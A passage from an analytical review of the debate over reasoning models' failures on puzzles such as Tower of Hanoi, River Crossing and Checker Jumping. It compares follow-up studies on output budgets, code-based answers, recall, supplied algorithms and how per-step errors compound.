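- Tell the model how large its budget is and that it must not abbreviate, then compare the results with those from the original prompt.
- Ask for only the first 100 moves, once with eight disks and once with twelve. The correct answers are identical and equally short, so a difference in accuracy would show that the stated size of the puzzle affects the model.

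*A model of errors in transformers* reports an experiment close to the last of these. It keeps the puzzle at ten disks and varies how many moves the model must give, with 200 samples for each length. Accuracy still falls as the number of moves grows, so the decline doesn't require a larger puzzle. The experiment doesn't rule out early stopping, since the model also predicts a longer answer when asked for more moves.

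### A few moves at a time

If the length of the answer is the problem, splitting the puzzle over many short replies should help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a fixed number of moves at a time and started each new prompt from the resulting position. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up.

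This is good evidence that a lack of room in the reply did not hold Gemini back, because no single reply had to be long, but it is weaker evidence about what did. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the "structural complexity" of the larger puzzles. But a trial succeeds only if every reply in it is correct, and a larger puzzle needs more replies, so the success rate can fall even if no single reply gets harder. They also say that splitting the task brought no significant improvement, but they compare Gemini's results with Apple's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1. To find out whether splitting the task helped Gemini, they would also have had to run Gemini on the whole puzzle in one reply.

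Splitting the puzzle also adds a difficulty. A model that writes the whole list of moves can follow the recursive pattern from the start, but one given a position from the middle of the game first has to work out how far the solution has got and which disk comes next. This makes splitting an imperfect control, because it removes one possible cause of failure but adds another.

In a second experiment, two copies of the model took turns. Each saw the other's latest moves, worked out the current position from them and proposed the next few. This went worse, and failures began at four disks, a puzzle that takes only 15 moves. In most trials the models made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without reaching the goal. Since Apple's models were nearly perfect on five disks in a single reply, the failures at four probably come from the two-model arrangement and shouldn't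 count as evidence of a limit on what the model can work out.

Su and colleagues had models play one move at a time. They connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without extended thinking, to a simulated puzzle with two commands, one to move a disk and one to end the game. The simulator refused illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one. At every turn, the model received its instructions and all its previous moves, so neither reply length nor the need to remember the position could explain a failure.

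The models nevertheless started failing on smaller puzzles than they did when writing out the whole solution at once. They tended to get stuck in loops. With eight disks, when a model returned to an earlier position, it continued as it had before about 40% of the time. Su and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models follow fixed patterns and succeed only when the pattern happens to be the solution.

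That figure is hard to judge without the number of visits, because a player choosing moves at random would also repeat itself. Most positions offer three legal moves, so there are about nine possible two-move continuations. Over ten visits to the same position, about 38% of a random player's two-move continuations would be repeats, but only about 15% of its three-move continuations would be. Su and colleagues found similar curves for both lengths, which suggests more repetition than chance would produce.

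They also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a random one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two players choose each move equally often and 1 when their choices never overlap. As the puzzles grew, the models' choices moved away from both. The growing distance from perfect play shows that the models played worse, but the distance from random play shows much less, because any consistent player differs from a random one. Even a perfect player, who always makes the same move in a given position, has a divergence of about 0.46 from a player choosing among three moves at random.

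The larger weakness is that Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so a single unlucky game could shift the apparent point of collapse. Neither of the models that played move by move was a reasoning model, so the result is weak evidence about the reasoning models at the centre of the Apple dispute. Su and colleagues suggest only that something similar might happen with those models.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, got a very different result with reasoning models. They put the solution strategy in the prompt and compared three arrangements. In the first, the model wrote the whole solution in one reply. In the second, it wrote as many moves as it could, stopped when it chose to, and continued from the new position in a fresh prompt. In the third, each call supplied only the current position and asked for one move. This generally worked best. On Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks,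 OpenAI's o4-mini made an error on at most 8% of attempts at any step.

The individual moves of a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle are thus fairly easy for a model that is given the strategy and the current position. This counts against the idea that models fail on larger puzzles because of the puzzles' structure. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a run of more than a million moves without a mistake, achieved by splitting the work into single moves and adding further checks. The supplied strategy and the use of reasoning models probably help explain the contrast with Su and colleagues, but no experiment has changed these one at a time.

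The second arrangement also tests the early-stopping explanation, because the model can stop at any point without penalty. If stopping early were the only problem, this arrangement should work as well as asking for one move per call. It generally didn't, although GPT-5.2 was an exception on larger puzzles. Pushkin and Abbé explain that GPT-5.2 tends to keep making correct moves after a correct first move, so starting from an easy position can get it through a hard one.

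### What "harder" means

Apple's main measure of difficulty is the number of moves in the solution, which the paper calls compositional depth. Lawsen objects that this confuses long puzzles with hard ones, and proposes looking at how many choices the solver has and how much work it takes to find the right one. These are different scales, as a comparison of three puzzles on which Apple's models ran into trouble shows:

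| Puzzle | Moves in the shortest solution | Legal moves in a position | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | 2 or 3 | 6,561 |
| Checker Jumping, 4 of each colour | 24 | at most 2 | 630 |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs, two seats | 11 | 9 at the start | 44 |

Tower of Hanoi is by far the largest of the three puzzles in both length and number of positions, yet the models could do nearly as well on it as on the other two, or better. Shojaee and colleagues recognise this, so they mainly compare sizes of the same puzzle.

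Lawsen's alternative has problems too. He gives Tower of Hanoi a "branching factor" (the number of choices per move) of 1. That is true only for a solver who already knows the rule for picking the next move, since nearly every position has three legal moves. For Blocks World, he gives a number that grows with the square of the number of blocks. But Apple's version has only three stacks, and the player can move the top block of any stack to either of the others, so there are never more than six choices, however many blocks there are. The size of the search doesn't explain the failures on River Crossing either, because a person could draw all 44 positions on a sheet of paper.

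Other features that these numbers don't measure also matter. In Tower of Hanoi, the player can reverse any move, so no legal move makes the puzzle unsolvable. In Checker Jumping, the pieces can't move backward, so one wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable. In River Crossing, the player must check who is with whom on both banks at every move.

Two puzzles with equally long solutions can differ greatly in difficulty. Checker Jumping with 15 checkers of each colour takes 255 moves, the same as Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. When Pushkin and Abbé asked GPT-5.2 for one move at a time on this Checker Jumping puzzle, it was almost always right at most steps but wrong more than half the time at a few. They found the same pattern for o4-mini starting at 12 checkers of each colour (168 moves). They found no such hard steps in Tower of Hanoi, even at 4,095 moves. Averaging accuracy over all the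 moves would hide this difference.

The hard steps also varied between models. On Checker Jumping with 13 checkers of each colour, Pushkin and Abbé found that two models made errors on largely different steps, while repeated samples from the same model had errors on much more similar steps. So a step can be hard for one model without being hard in itself, and a failure there is poor evidence of a limit that all such models share.

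A larger problem isn't always harder, as Gemini's results on River Crossing showed. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which tested 101 models on 44 kinds of automatically generated problem, found another example in cryptarithmetic, where the solver replaces letters with digits to make a sum correct. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS improved from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer, perhaps because longer words give more clues about each letter. On graph colouring, where neighbouring points must have different colours, the same model fell from 100% to 77% as the number of points rose from 12 to 40. The paper calls this "relatively stable", but a drop of 23 percentage points is considerable.

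A tester who wants to know what a model finds hard should therefore change one scale at a time. They can vary only the length by keeping ten disks and asking for more or fewer moves. They can vary the search without changing the length by comparing five pairs in a three-seat boat with seven pairs in a four-seat boat. Both puzzles can be solved in 11 crossings, but the second is easier to work out because one pair can ferry the others across. If a model solves the second and fails the first, the length of the answer can't be the reason.

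### Choosing the sizes

BeyondBench is one of the few benchmarks that account for the output budget when setting problem size. Its program estimates the tokens for the prompt and the solution, adds a reserve of 15% of the budget for the model's reasoning, and requires the total to stay below 85% of the budget. If a problem is too long, the program cuts its size by a fifth, rounds down and tries again. For Tower of Hanoi, Srivastava and colleagues assume 12 tokens per move and set a safe limit of eight disks for a budget of 32,000 tokens and ten for 128,000.

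These limits are more cautious than the formula requires. Both leave about 113 tokens of thinking per move. By the same standard, Apple's 64,000-token budget would be enough for nine disks, which covers the sizes where its models collapsed but not ten to twelve disks.

Even with sizes limited this way, Srivastava and colleagues found that most open models could handle three to five disks and failed completely from six, even though a six-disk answer takes only about 760 tokens. On puzzles of 127 moves, ordinary models typically made their first mistake at step 23 and reasoning models at step 89, both far from the end of the budget.

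After each reply, the program counts the tokens and labels the reply "valid" up to 85% of the budget, "warning" up to 100% and "overflow" beyond that. If the service enforces the limit, the "overflow" label misses replies that were cut off, because they end at the limit and are labeled "warning", like long replies that finished normally. Cutting sizes by a fifth is also too coarse for Tower of Hanoi. If 13 disks don't fit, the program tries 10 next, although 11 or 12 might have fit.

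A better procedure would keep the idea and change these details:

1. Write a program that produces the correct answer at each size, in exactly the format the prompt requests, and count its tokens with the tokenizer of the model under test. Estimates of ten or twelve tokens per move are good enough for planning but not for sizes close to the limit.
2. Run the model on small puzzles it can solve and measure how many thinking tokens it uses per move. Multiply this by the number of moves at the larger sizes and add the answer. If the prompt asks for the list in the thinking as well, count it twice.
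3. Keep the sizes whose total stays below about 85% of the budget, lowering the size one disk at a time. When comparing models, use only sizes that fit the smallest budget among them, because otherwise the models take different tests.
4. Record why each reply ended, which most services report along with the text. Then count separately the replies that hit the limit, those that stopped early with a legal but unfinished list, those with an illegal move and those with no list at all.
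5. Repeat the largest sizes with a different budget. If a larger one isn't available, halve it.

The last step is the most direct control for the budget, since it changes nothing else. Drawing more samples is no substitute, because each sample has the same limit as the first. Shojaee and colleagues gave the models more computation this way, and both kinds still failed on the hardest puzzles, but the limit on each reply stayed the same. Su and colleagues unintentionally came closer to the right test when they repeated Apple's one-reply experiment with less than half the budget. No reply ran out of room, yet the models' accuracy still collapsed by the time the puzzle had eight disks.

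## Asking for the answer in another form, such as code

Even when the full list of moves fits in the output budget, asking for it tests two abilities at once. The model has to know how to solve the puzzle, and it has to write out every move without a slip. Asking for a program can separate the two. Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, but this short program in Lua, a scripting language, prints them all:

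```lua
function hanoi(n, from, to, spare)
  if n == 0 then return end
  hanoi(n - 1, from, spare, to)
  print(n, from, to)
  hanoi(n - 1, spare, to, from)
end
hanoi(15, 0, 2, 1)
```

The standard recursive function for solving the Tower of Hanoi calls itself twice, once to move the smaller disks off the largest and once to put them back on top of it. If a model can write this program but can't list the moves, it has the method in some form, and its difficulty is in writing out the moves.

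### Lawsen's Lua test

Lawsen asked four models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5) to solve the puzzle with 15 disks by writing "a Lua function that prints the solution when called". He reports "very high accuracy" with answers of under 5,000 tokens, and concludes that the models reason correctly once they no longer have to list every move. He concedes in a footnote that his budget didn't allow enough trials for a statistically strong result. He doesn't give the number of trials or the success rates, or say whether he ran the programs.

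Lawsen also changed more than the form of the answer. His prompt names the Tower of Hanoi, while Apple's describes the pegs, disks and rules without using the name. A model that sees the name can recall a well-known program for solving the puzzle. Lawsen also describes his models as the same ones Apple tested, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in Apple's study.

The program for 15 disks is the same as the program for three with one number changed, so success at 15 is no more impressive than success at three.

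### Recall as a rival explanation

The recursive program is in many textbooks and tutorials, so a model could reproduce it from memory without being able to work out a method for a puzzle it hasn't seen. Shojaee and colleagues make this point in their reply to critics, where they say that standard programs for their puzzles are probably in the models' training data. This is slightly at odds with their reason for choosing puzzles, which was to avoid problems the models had already seen. But both can be true, because the program is far more common on the web than a written-out list of 1,023 moves.

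Lawsen's inference has another gap besides recall. Even a model that understands the program may be unable to follow it for hundreds of steps, and Apple's test required following it. His result therefore supports the modest claim that the models could produce a correct method for a famous puzzle. It supports his broader claim, that the failures on the list had nothing to do with reasoning, only if carrying out a known procedure doesn't count as reasoning.

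### The same puzzle answered in four ways

A better experiment gives the same models the same sizes and changes only how they answer. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, did this with Apple's four puzzles and two pairs of models: DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with and without thinking. They ran each combination five times. In one condition, the model wrote a Python program and a computer ran it. In another, it wrote something close to Python and then worked through the code itself. In a third, it could spread the list over up to five replies and keep notes between them. These are R1's results on Tower of Hanoi:

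| How R1 answered | 7 disks | 9 disks | 11 disks | 13 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed the moves in one reply | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Listed the moves over several replies, with notes | 3/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Wrote code and worked through it itself | 3/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Wrote code that a computer ran | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

Nine disks is the most informative size, because the full list of moves takes less than a tenth of R1's output budget. At that size, R1 failed whenever it had to produce the moves itself and succeeded whenever a computer produced them. Five trials are few, but the other three models also scored 5/5 with a computer and 0/5 in every other condition at nine disks. For this puzzle, these results are much better evidence than Lawsen's that the trouble lies in execution.

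On Blocks World, another of the puzzles, R1 failed every time with nine or eleven blocks when it had to answer in one reply, but got four out of five right at both sizes when it could use several replies and keep notes, so a change of form helped without any code. On the same puzzle, V3's programs succeeded once in five tries at every size from three to 13 blocks, and those Qwen 3 wrote without thinking succeeded twice in five at every size, probably because a program that works for three blocks also works for 13. If so, V3's six successes amount to one good program, and the larger sizes add no evidence.

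Song and colleagues also report that R1's programs solved River Crossing in four out of five runs with 3 to 13 pairs. They say they kept Apple's boat sizes, but with Apple's three-seat boat, the instances with seven or more pairs have no solution, so no program can have solved them. Either the boat was larger than reported or the grader accepted illegal crossings. If the grader accepted illegal crossings, even the scores for three and five pairs would be unreliable.

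On Checker Jumping, every model scored zero in every condition with three or more checkers of each colour, across 480 runs. Song and colleagues conclude that some hard reasoning problems remain out of reach even with tools. That is hard to believe of the puzzle with three checkers of each colour, which has at most 140 positions and which a short search program solves instantly. The models may have written bad programs, but a fault in the grader or a mismatch in the format would also produce 480 zeros. The paper doesn't describe what was wrong with the programs. Its main claim, that reasoning models with tools consistently beat ordinary ones, also conflicts with its results on Tower of Hanoi, where all four models had perfect scores when a computer ran their code.

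### A puzzle with no published solution

To rule out recall, the tester needs a puzzle for which the textbook program is wrong. For example, the tester can take Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, choose random legal arrangements for the start and the goal, and add an arbitrary rule, such as that disk 4 may never rest on the middle peg. Ten disks can be arranged on three pegs in only 59,049 ways, so the tester can quickly check by search that a solution exists. The model then answers the same puzzle twice, once with a list of moves and once with a program that the tester runs.

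If the program works and the list doesn't, the model can't have succeeded by recalling a finished solution. If both fail, the model may not have found a method. If only the list is right, the model may have solved this instance without a general method, or it may be bad at programming.

Even with an unfamiliar puzzle, asking for code may not test planning, because a model can write a program that encodes the rules and finds the solution with breadth-first search, a standard textbook algorithm. Writing such a program requires the model to turn unfamiliar rules into correct code, but not to find a plan itself. To test planning, a tester has to forbid search or make the puzzle too large for a plain search to finish in time.

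The closest published experiment is by Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PuzzlePlex*, a set of 15 kinds of puzzle. They wrote some of these themselves and took the others from a puzzle column in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. The models may have read descriptions of the puzzles, but nobody had published strategies for solving them. In one setting, the models played by giving moves. In the other, they wrote programs that played for them, with 32 programs per model and puzzle. Scores run from 0 to 1, and these are for single-player puzzles without chance, at the higher of two difficulty levels:

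| Player | Giving moves | Average program | Best of 32 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Hand-written strategies | 0.83 | – | – |

At the easier level, R1 fell even further, from 0.64 with moves to 0.33 with programs. This is the reverse of the Tower of Hanoi result. If strong models knew how to solve these puzzles and only had trouble writing out the moves, their programs should have done better than their moves, but on average they did worse. That makes recall a more plausible explanation of the perfect Tower of Hanoi programs.

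But code can fail for other reasons. Across the puzzles in each setting, 20% of R1's games ended in an illegal move when it gave the moves itself, and practically none did when its programs played. Instead, 16% of the program runs failed on syntax errors, 11% crashed and 18% failed because the code didn't meet the stated requirements. The average therefore counts programs that never played along with programs that played badly. A program also has to handle instances the model hasn't seen, whereas a model that gives the moves itself can use the current position to choose each one.

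Gemini's best program did much better than Gemini did when playing the puzzles directly. Gemini could evidently write good code for some of these puzzles, but Long and colleagues chose the best program by its score, which was not available to the model. All of these numbers are rough. The paper gives R1's easy-level score as 0.64 with a margin of error of 1.38, which is wider than the whole scale.

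When Long and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and o4-mini a list of the legal moves on two of the puzzles, both models' scores rose consistently. Part of their failure without the list therefore came from losing track of which moves were legal, rather than from choosing badly among legal moves.

A model that fails to write a working program may still know the method, just as it may when it fails to list the steps. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) studies models writing programs in Brainfuck, a language in which even simple arithmetic takes long strings of symbols. Successful models wrote a program in a familiar language that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers explained this strategy to weaker models, they accepted it but often failed to carry it out, for example by correcting the generated code by hand instead of fixing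 the generator. The successful runs also suggest that asking for a Tower of Hanoi program in a rare language wouldn't rule out recall, because a capable model with tools can recall the Python version and translate it.

### What a test without tools measures

Critics of Apple's study also asked why anyone should test a model without tools, since a programmer faced with 1,023 moves would write a program. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, call the difference between working with and without tools an "agentic gap". In their view, the models fail at execution because the test gives them no way to act, so the collapse reflects that restriction rather than the models' reasoning.

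Their evidence comes from River Crossing. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed with five pairs and a three-seat boat, and in some attempts it labeled solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o, an ordinary model, solved puzzles with up to five pairs, usually by breadth-first search. With 20 pairs and a four-seat boat, GPT-4o wrote and ran a program based on a faulty rule, then presented the illegal result as a solution. o4-mini's first plan was also wrong, but it simulated the plan, found the error and switched to a working strategy of ferrying the pairs across.

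The contrast between the two models is interesting, but it rests on three cited chat logs. The 20-pair puzzle is also a poor example of a harder problem, because with a four-seat boat it can be solved by repeating a ferrying routine. Khan and colleagues say GPT-4o was right to rule out an exhaustive search at this size, but a search that tracks only the number of actors and agents on each bank has just 122 legal positions to consider.

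Their example also shows that tools can do more than carry out a plan. When o4-mini ran its program, the result showed that its plan was wrong. A model that lists its moves in a single reply gets no such feedback. To find out whether execution alone was the obstacle, the tester has to run the program only after the model has submitted it, as Song and colleagues did.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that letting a model use tools would test something different. They compare the critics to a student who complains about having to integrate by hand in a mathematics exam when software could do it instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. They also cite the Chinese room, philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding a word, and argue that a model can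 likewise use tools without understanding the problem.

The exam comparison is partly fair. A teacher who wants to know whether a student can integrate is right to take away the software, but an exam that required 1,023 nearly identical steps, with no credit after a single slip, would mostly test care and stamina. The Chinese room is a weaker argument for Apple's side, because the person in the room faithfully follows a procedure, which is exactly what a move list requires. If someone can do that without understanding, a correct list isn't evidence of understanding either.

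Shojaee and colleagues also ask how a model that can't reliably carry out steps on its own could be expected to write complex code. The results of Song and colleagues show that a model can write a program to solve a puzzle without being able to carry out the steps itself, at least when the puzzle is familiar. R1 wrote the program every time, even though it never got the nine-disk list right.

*The Deterministic Horizon* takes a position between the two sides. It reports that leading models become less accurate on tasks that need an exact chain of steps as their written reasoning gets longer, with a threshold at roughly 19 to 31 steps. It attributes this to a limit on how much exact information the models can track, and recommends handing such tasks to tools. On this view, models need tools because they have a real limit, and that need is a reason to measure the limit. But the threshold can't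 be universal, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves of Tower of Hanoi in Apple's tests.

Apple asks what a model can work out and carry through in its own text, while Khan and colleagues ask what it can get done with the software it would normally have. The second question is more useful to someone deciding whether to use a model at work. *Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, for example, reports that tools help across different domains and make reasoning more efficient. A model may be unable to carry out a procedure unaided but still solve the problem with Python, so a test with or without Python answers only one of the two questions.

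Khan and colleagues sensibly propose testing models both ways. This is compatible with Apple's reply, in which Apple grants that tools become valuable when the program is unknown and the model has to develop it. The changed puzzle is such a case, and both sides should accept the result of testing models on it.

### Analogies with invented alphabets

An earlier dispute was about the same question. In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees that "a b c" changes to "a b d" and has to change "i j k" in the same way, which gives "i j l". Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most of the paper's analogy problems, including letter-string problems.

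Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, suspected that the models' success on letter analogies depended largely on the familiar alphabet. They shuffled the letters or replaced them with symbols, and showed the new order in the prompt. For example, if the alphabet runs k, d, w, f, m, r, b and "k d w" changes to "k d f", then "f m r" should change to "f m b". People still did well on such problems, but the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dropped sharply.

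In a reply, *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu argued that the new alphabets had added a second task, which was to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar order. Language models of that time were bad at counting. When GPT-4 could write and run code to find the positions, it did about as well as people. On this reading, scores dropped because the models had trouble counting, not because they were unable to draw analogies.

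Here, the code only turns letters into numbers, and the model still has to find the rule, whereas a Tower of Hanoi program contains the entire solution. The model is also less likely to be recalling answers, since nobody has published any for an alphabet invented for the experiment. But turning "k d w" into "1 2 3" makes the problem more familiar, because the model's training data contain many number sequences.

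Lewis and Mitchell had also checked that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new order. This suggests the models weren't completely unable to read the alphabet, though finding one letter's neighbor is easier than finding several while looking for a rule. Their objection and the reply are partly compatible, because GPT-4 may have been able to find the rule but not flexible enough to apply it in an unfamiliar alphabet without help.

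These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2022 and 2023 and had no long chain of thought in which to count. When Beger and colleagues tested o3 on the text version of ConceptARC, access to Python barely changed its accuracy. This suggests that difficulty locating items no longer limited such a model, but confirming this for invented alphabets would require rerunning the letter-string problems.

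### Getting the answer out of the reply

Whatever form the answer takes, a program usually has to find it in the reply before another program can grade it. Shojaee and colleagues searched the text for patterns such as "moves =" followed by a list, and also accepted some other lists in brackets. A parser that is too strict rejects correct answers in an unexpected layout, while one that is too lenient may pick up a list that the model tried and then discarded.

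Some replies can't be parsed because they contain no answer. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on a sliding-tile puzzle. Most failures were illegal moves, but one model produced a burst of parsing errors because its replies included no list of moves. A better parser can't fix that, so a tester has to read a sample of the rejected replies to learn whether they lack an answer or the parser missed it.

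Apple's format filter keeps layout mistakes out of the scores, but it also removes the replies that Lawsen's argument is about, which describe the pattern, offer a program or explain why the puzzle can't be solved. This can make the score too low or too high. Suppose a model gives 40 replies, of which 25 are in the right format and five of those are correct. The filtered score is 20%. If all 15 discarded replies contained a correct solution in another form, the model solved half of the problems. If none did, it solved 12.5%.

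Shojaee and colleagues don't report how many replies they discarded. They report a figure of 44.1% for R1 on Blocks World with four blocks. If that figure is a simple share, it requires at least 34 replies, so discarding replies from a set of 25 can't explain it.

How a test treats badly formatted replies can change which model looks better. When the models in *PuzzlePlex* gave moves themselves, R1 finished 79% of its games without an error and Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 72%. But Long and colleagues couldn't extract a move in 17% of Gemini's games, compared with 1% of R1's. If those games are left out, as they would be under Apple's filter, Gemini finished about 86% of the rest and R1 about 80%. Readers can calculate both versions because Long and colleagues published the count for each type of failure, but Apple's published figures don't let anyone outside its team do the same.

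## Giving the model the algorithm

A model that fails at Tower of Hanoi may have failed at planning (working out which moves to make) or at execution (carrying them out). Asking for a program removes most of the execution, while putting the algorithm in the prompt removes the planning.

If accuracy rises once the model has the method, planning was at least part of the problem. If accuracy stays the same, the model has trouble with execution, but it may have trouble with planning as well. A model that can't carry out the method at a given difficulty will fail there even when it no longer has to find the method itself.

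### Apple's experiment

Shojaee and colleagues ran this control on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. They added the algorithm to the usual prompt as pseudocode, a program written in half-formal English. They expected this to help, since finding a solution should take far more computation than following one. But accuracy hardly changed on either puzzle, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. They conclude that the models are limited in carrying out logical steps as well as in finding a solution.

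The Tower of Hanoi pseudocode is the standard recursion. The models very probably knew it already, since several of them could write it as a program on request, so adding it to the prompt may have changed nothing. The result still has some value, because a model that knows the method and fails anyway must be failing at something else. But it can't show what happens when a model gains a method it lacked.

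With a recursive algorithm, the model also has to work out the next move itself. To move eight disks, the procedure calls itself for seven, then six, and so on down to one, so eight calls are open before the model can write its first move. The model then has to remember where each call left off and which peg is the source, the target or the spare, because these roles change from call to call. Eight disks take 255 calls, one for each move. A computer keeps track of them automatically in a structure called a stack, but a model has to do so in its text or its internal computation.

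Both prompts end with a statement that the model "can use" the algorithm as a scratchpad, so following the pseudocode was optional. Shojaee and colleagues don't report how often the models followed it.

"The Illusion of Thinking" added Checker Jumping in reply to critics who said that the Tower of Hanoi result might only reflect a well-known algorithm. The paper argued that if the critics were right, a supplied algorithm should help more with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. But the pseudocode it printed for Checker Jumping is a backtracking search, which tries legal moves until it solves the puzzle and goes back to try others when it gets stuck. The pseudocode contains no knowledge of the puzzle beyond the rules, and it relies on an undefined function, TryMove.

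A model following this text still has to search for a solution. With two checkers of each colour, the search tries 14 moves to find the eight that solve the puzzle. With three it tries 36 moves to find 15, and with four, the size at which the models collapsed, it tries 90 to find 24. The other 66 lead to dead ends, and the model has to undo them without losing its place. Shojaee and colleagues describe the task as "requiring only execution rather than problem-solving", which isn't true of this prompt.

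### A rule that names the next move

A fairer control would supply a rule that gives the next move directly. Tower of Hanoi has a simple one. With an even number of disks, the solver moves the smallest disk one peg to the right, or from the third peg back to the first, then makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk, and repeats. With an odd number, the smallest disk moves in the other direction. The solver needs to know only where the disks are and whether it has just moved the smallest one.

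Checker Jumping has an equally short rule, because each colour has at most one legal move at any time. With four checkers of each colour, the solver alternates colours, starting with red, in runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 moves, for a total of 24. With *n* checkers of each colour, the runs grow to *n* moves, stay at that length for three turns and shrink again.

A tester could compare the original prompt with one that adds the rule and tells the model to follow it. A third prompt could add the same amount of irrelevant text, in case the extra length matters. The tester should also give the model single positions from random points in the solution and ask for the next move. If it gets these right, it can apply the rule to single moves, and a failure on the full list is much stronger evidence of a problem with execution.

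Pushkin and Abbé put rules of this kind in their prompts. For Checker Jumping, the rules were to list the legal moves, work out the board after each, and reject any move that produces one of three patterns from which the puzzle can't be solved. Models still generally did worse in a single reply than with one move per call, which supports Apple's conclusion about execution with a better test than Apple's. But the experiment had no condition without the rules, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

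### How small errors add up

Execution can fail on a long task even when every step is easy. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its step accuracy. If the errors are independent and a single one ruins the task, the probability of completing *T* steps is *p*^*T*. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *s* and solving for *T* gives the horizon length, the number of steps a model can complete at that success rate:

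*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

At a 50% success rate, a step accuracy of 99% gives a horizon of 69 steps, and 99.9% gives 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the horizon about ten times as long. For Tower of Hanoi, the formula gives these values:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step | Step accuracy needed for 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 97.79% |
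| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99.46% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 99.73% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% | 99.86% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 99.93% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 99.98% |

If the error rate per move is constant, each extra disk roughly squares the success rate, because it roughly doubles the number of moves. Success then seems to collapse suddenly when plotted against the number of disks. R1's results in Apple's study fit this pattern well. Its 18.2% success rate with eight disks corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.3% per move, which predicts about 3% success with nine disks. At that rate, there is a more than 40% chance that 25 samples would contain no successes. A constant error rate can therefore explain R1's fall to zero at nine disks without a threshold at which reasoning breaks down.

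The same arithmetic does not explain the models' failures on the shorter puzzles, as Shojaee and colleagues point out. At 99% accuracy per step, a model would solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, about 90% of the time. For its success rate to fall to 5%, its accuracy per step would have to be about 76%. The equivalent figure for Checker Jumping with 24 moves is about 88%. Errors that frequent are not occasional slips in a procedure the model has mastered.

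The formula also makes assumptions that may not hold. Real steps differ in difficulty, and one step that the model gets right half the time halves its chance of finishing, however good it is at the rest. Errors may cluster in some replies and be absent from others. A model may also notice and repair a mistake, which Apple's simulator allowed to some extent because it didn't count a legal detour as a failure. If step accuracy were constant, the total number of disks wouldn't affect where the first mistake comes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with twelve disks than with ten, which is evidence against constant accuracy unless it happened by chance.

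### Keeping a running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the horizon formula under these assumptions and then test whether step accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The words provide the plan and the dictionary provides the knowledge, so in principle the model only has to execute the plan.

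In the first experiment, the models received one word per turn and answered without thinking. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have fallen to 50% only after about 69 turns. Larger models generally got through more turns, even though the task requires no additional knowledge.

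Part of this contrast comes from the design. The total starts at zero, so the first turn requires a lookup but no real addition, and near-perfect accuracy on that turn doesn't show that the model can do a full step reliably. Sinha and colleagues tested lookup and addition separately, and accuracy on each was much higher than on the combined task.

Sinha and colleagues then examined why accuracy falls in later turns. Two possible causes are the length of the context, meaning all the text the model takes as input, and the model's own earlier mistakes within it. To separate the two, they replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, though models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history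 rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a pattern of errors.

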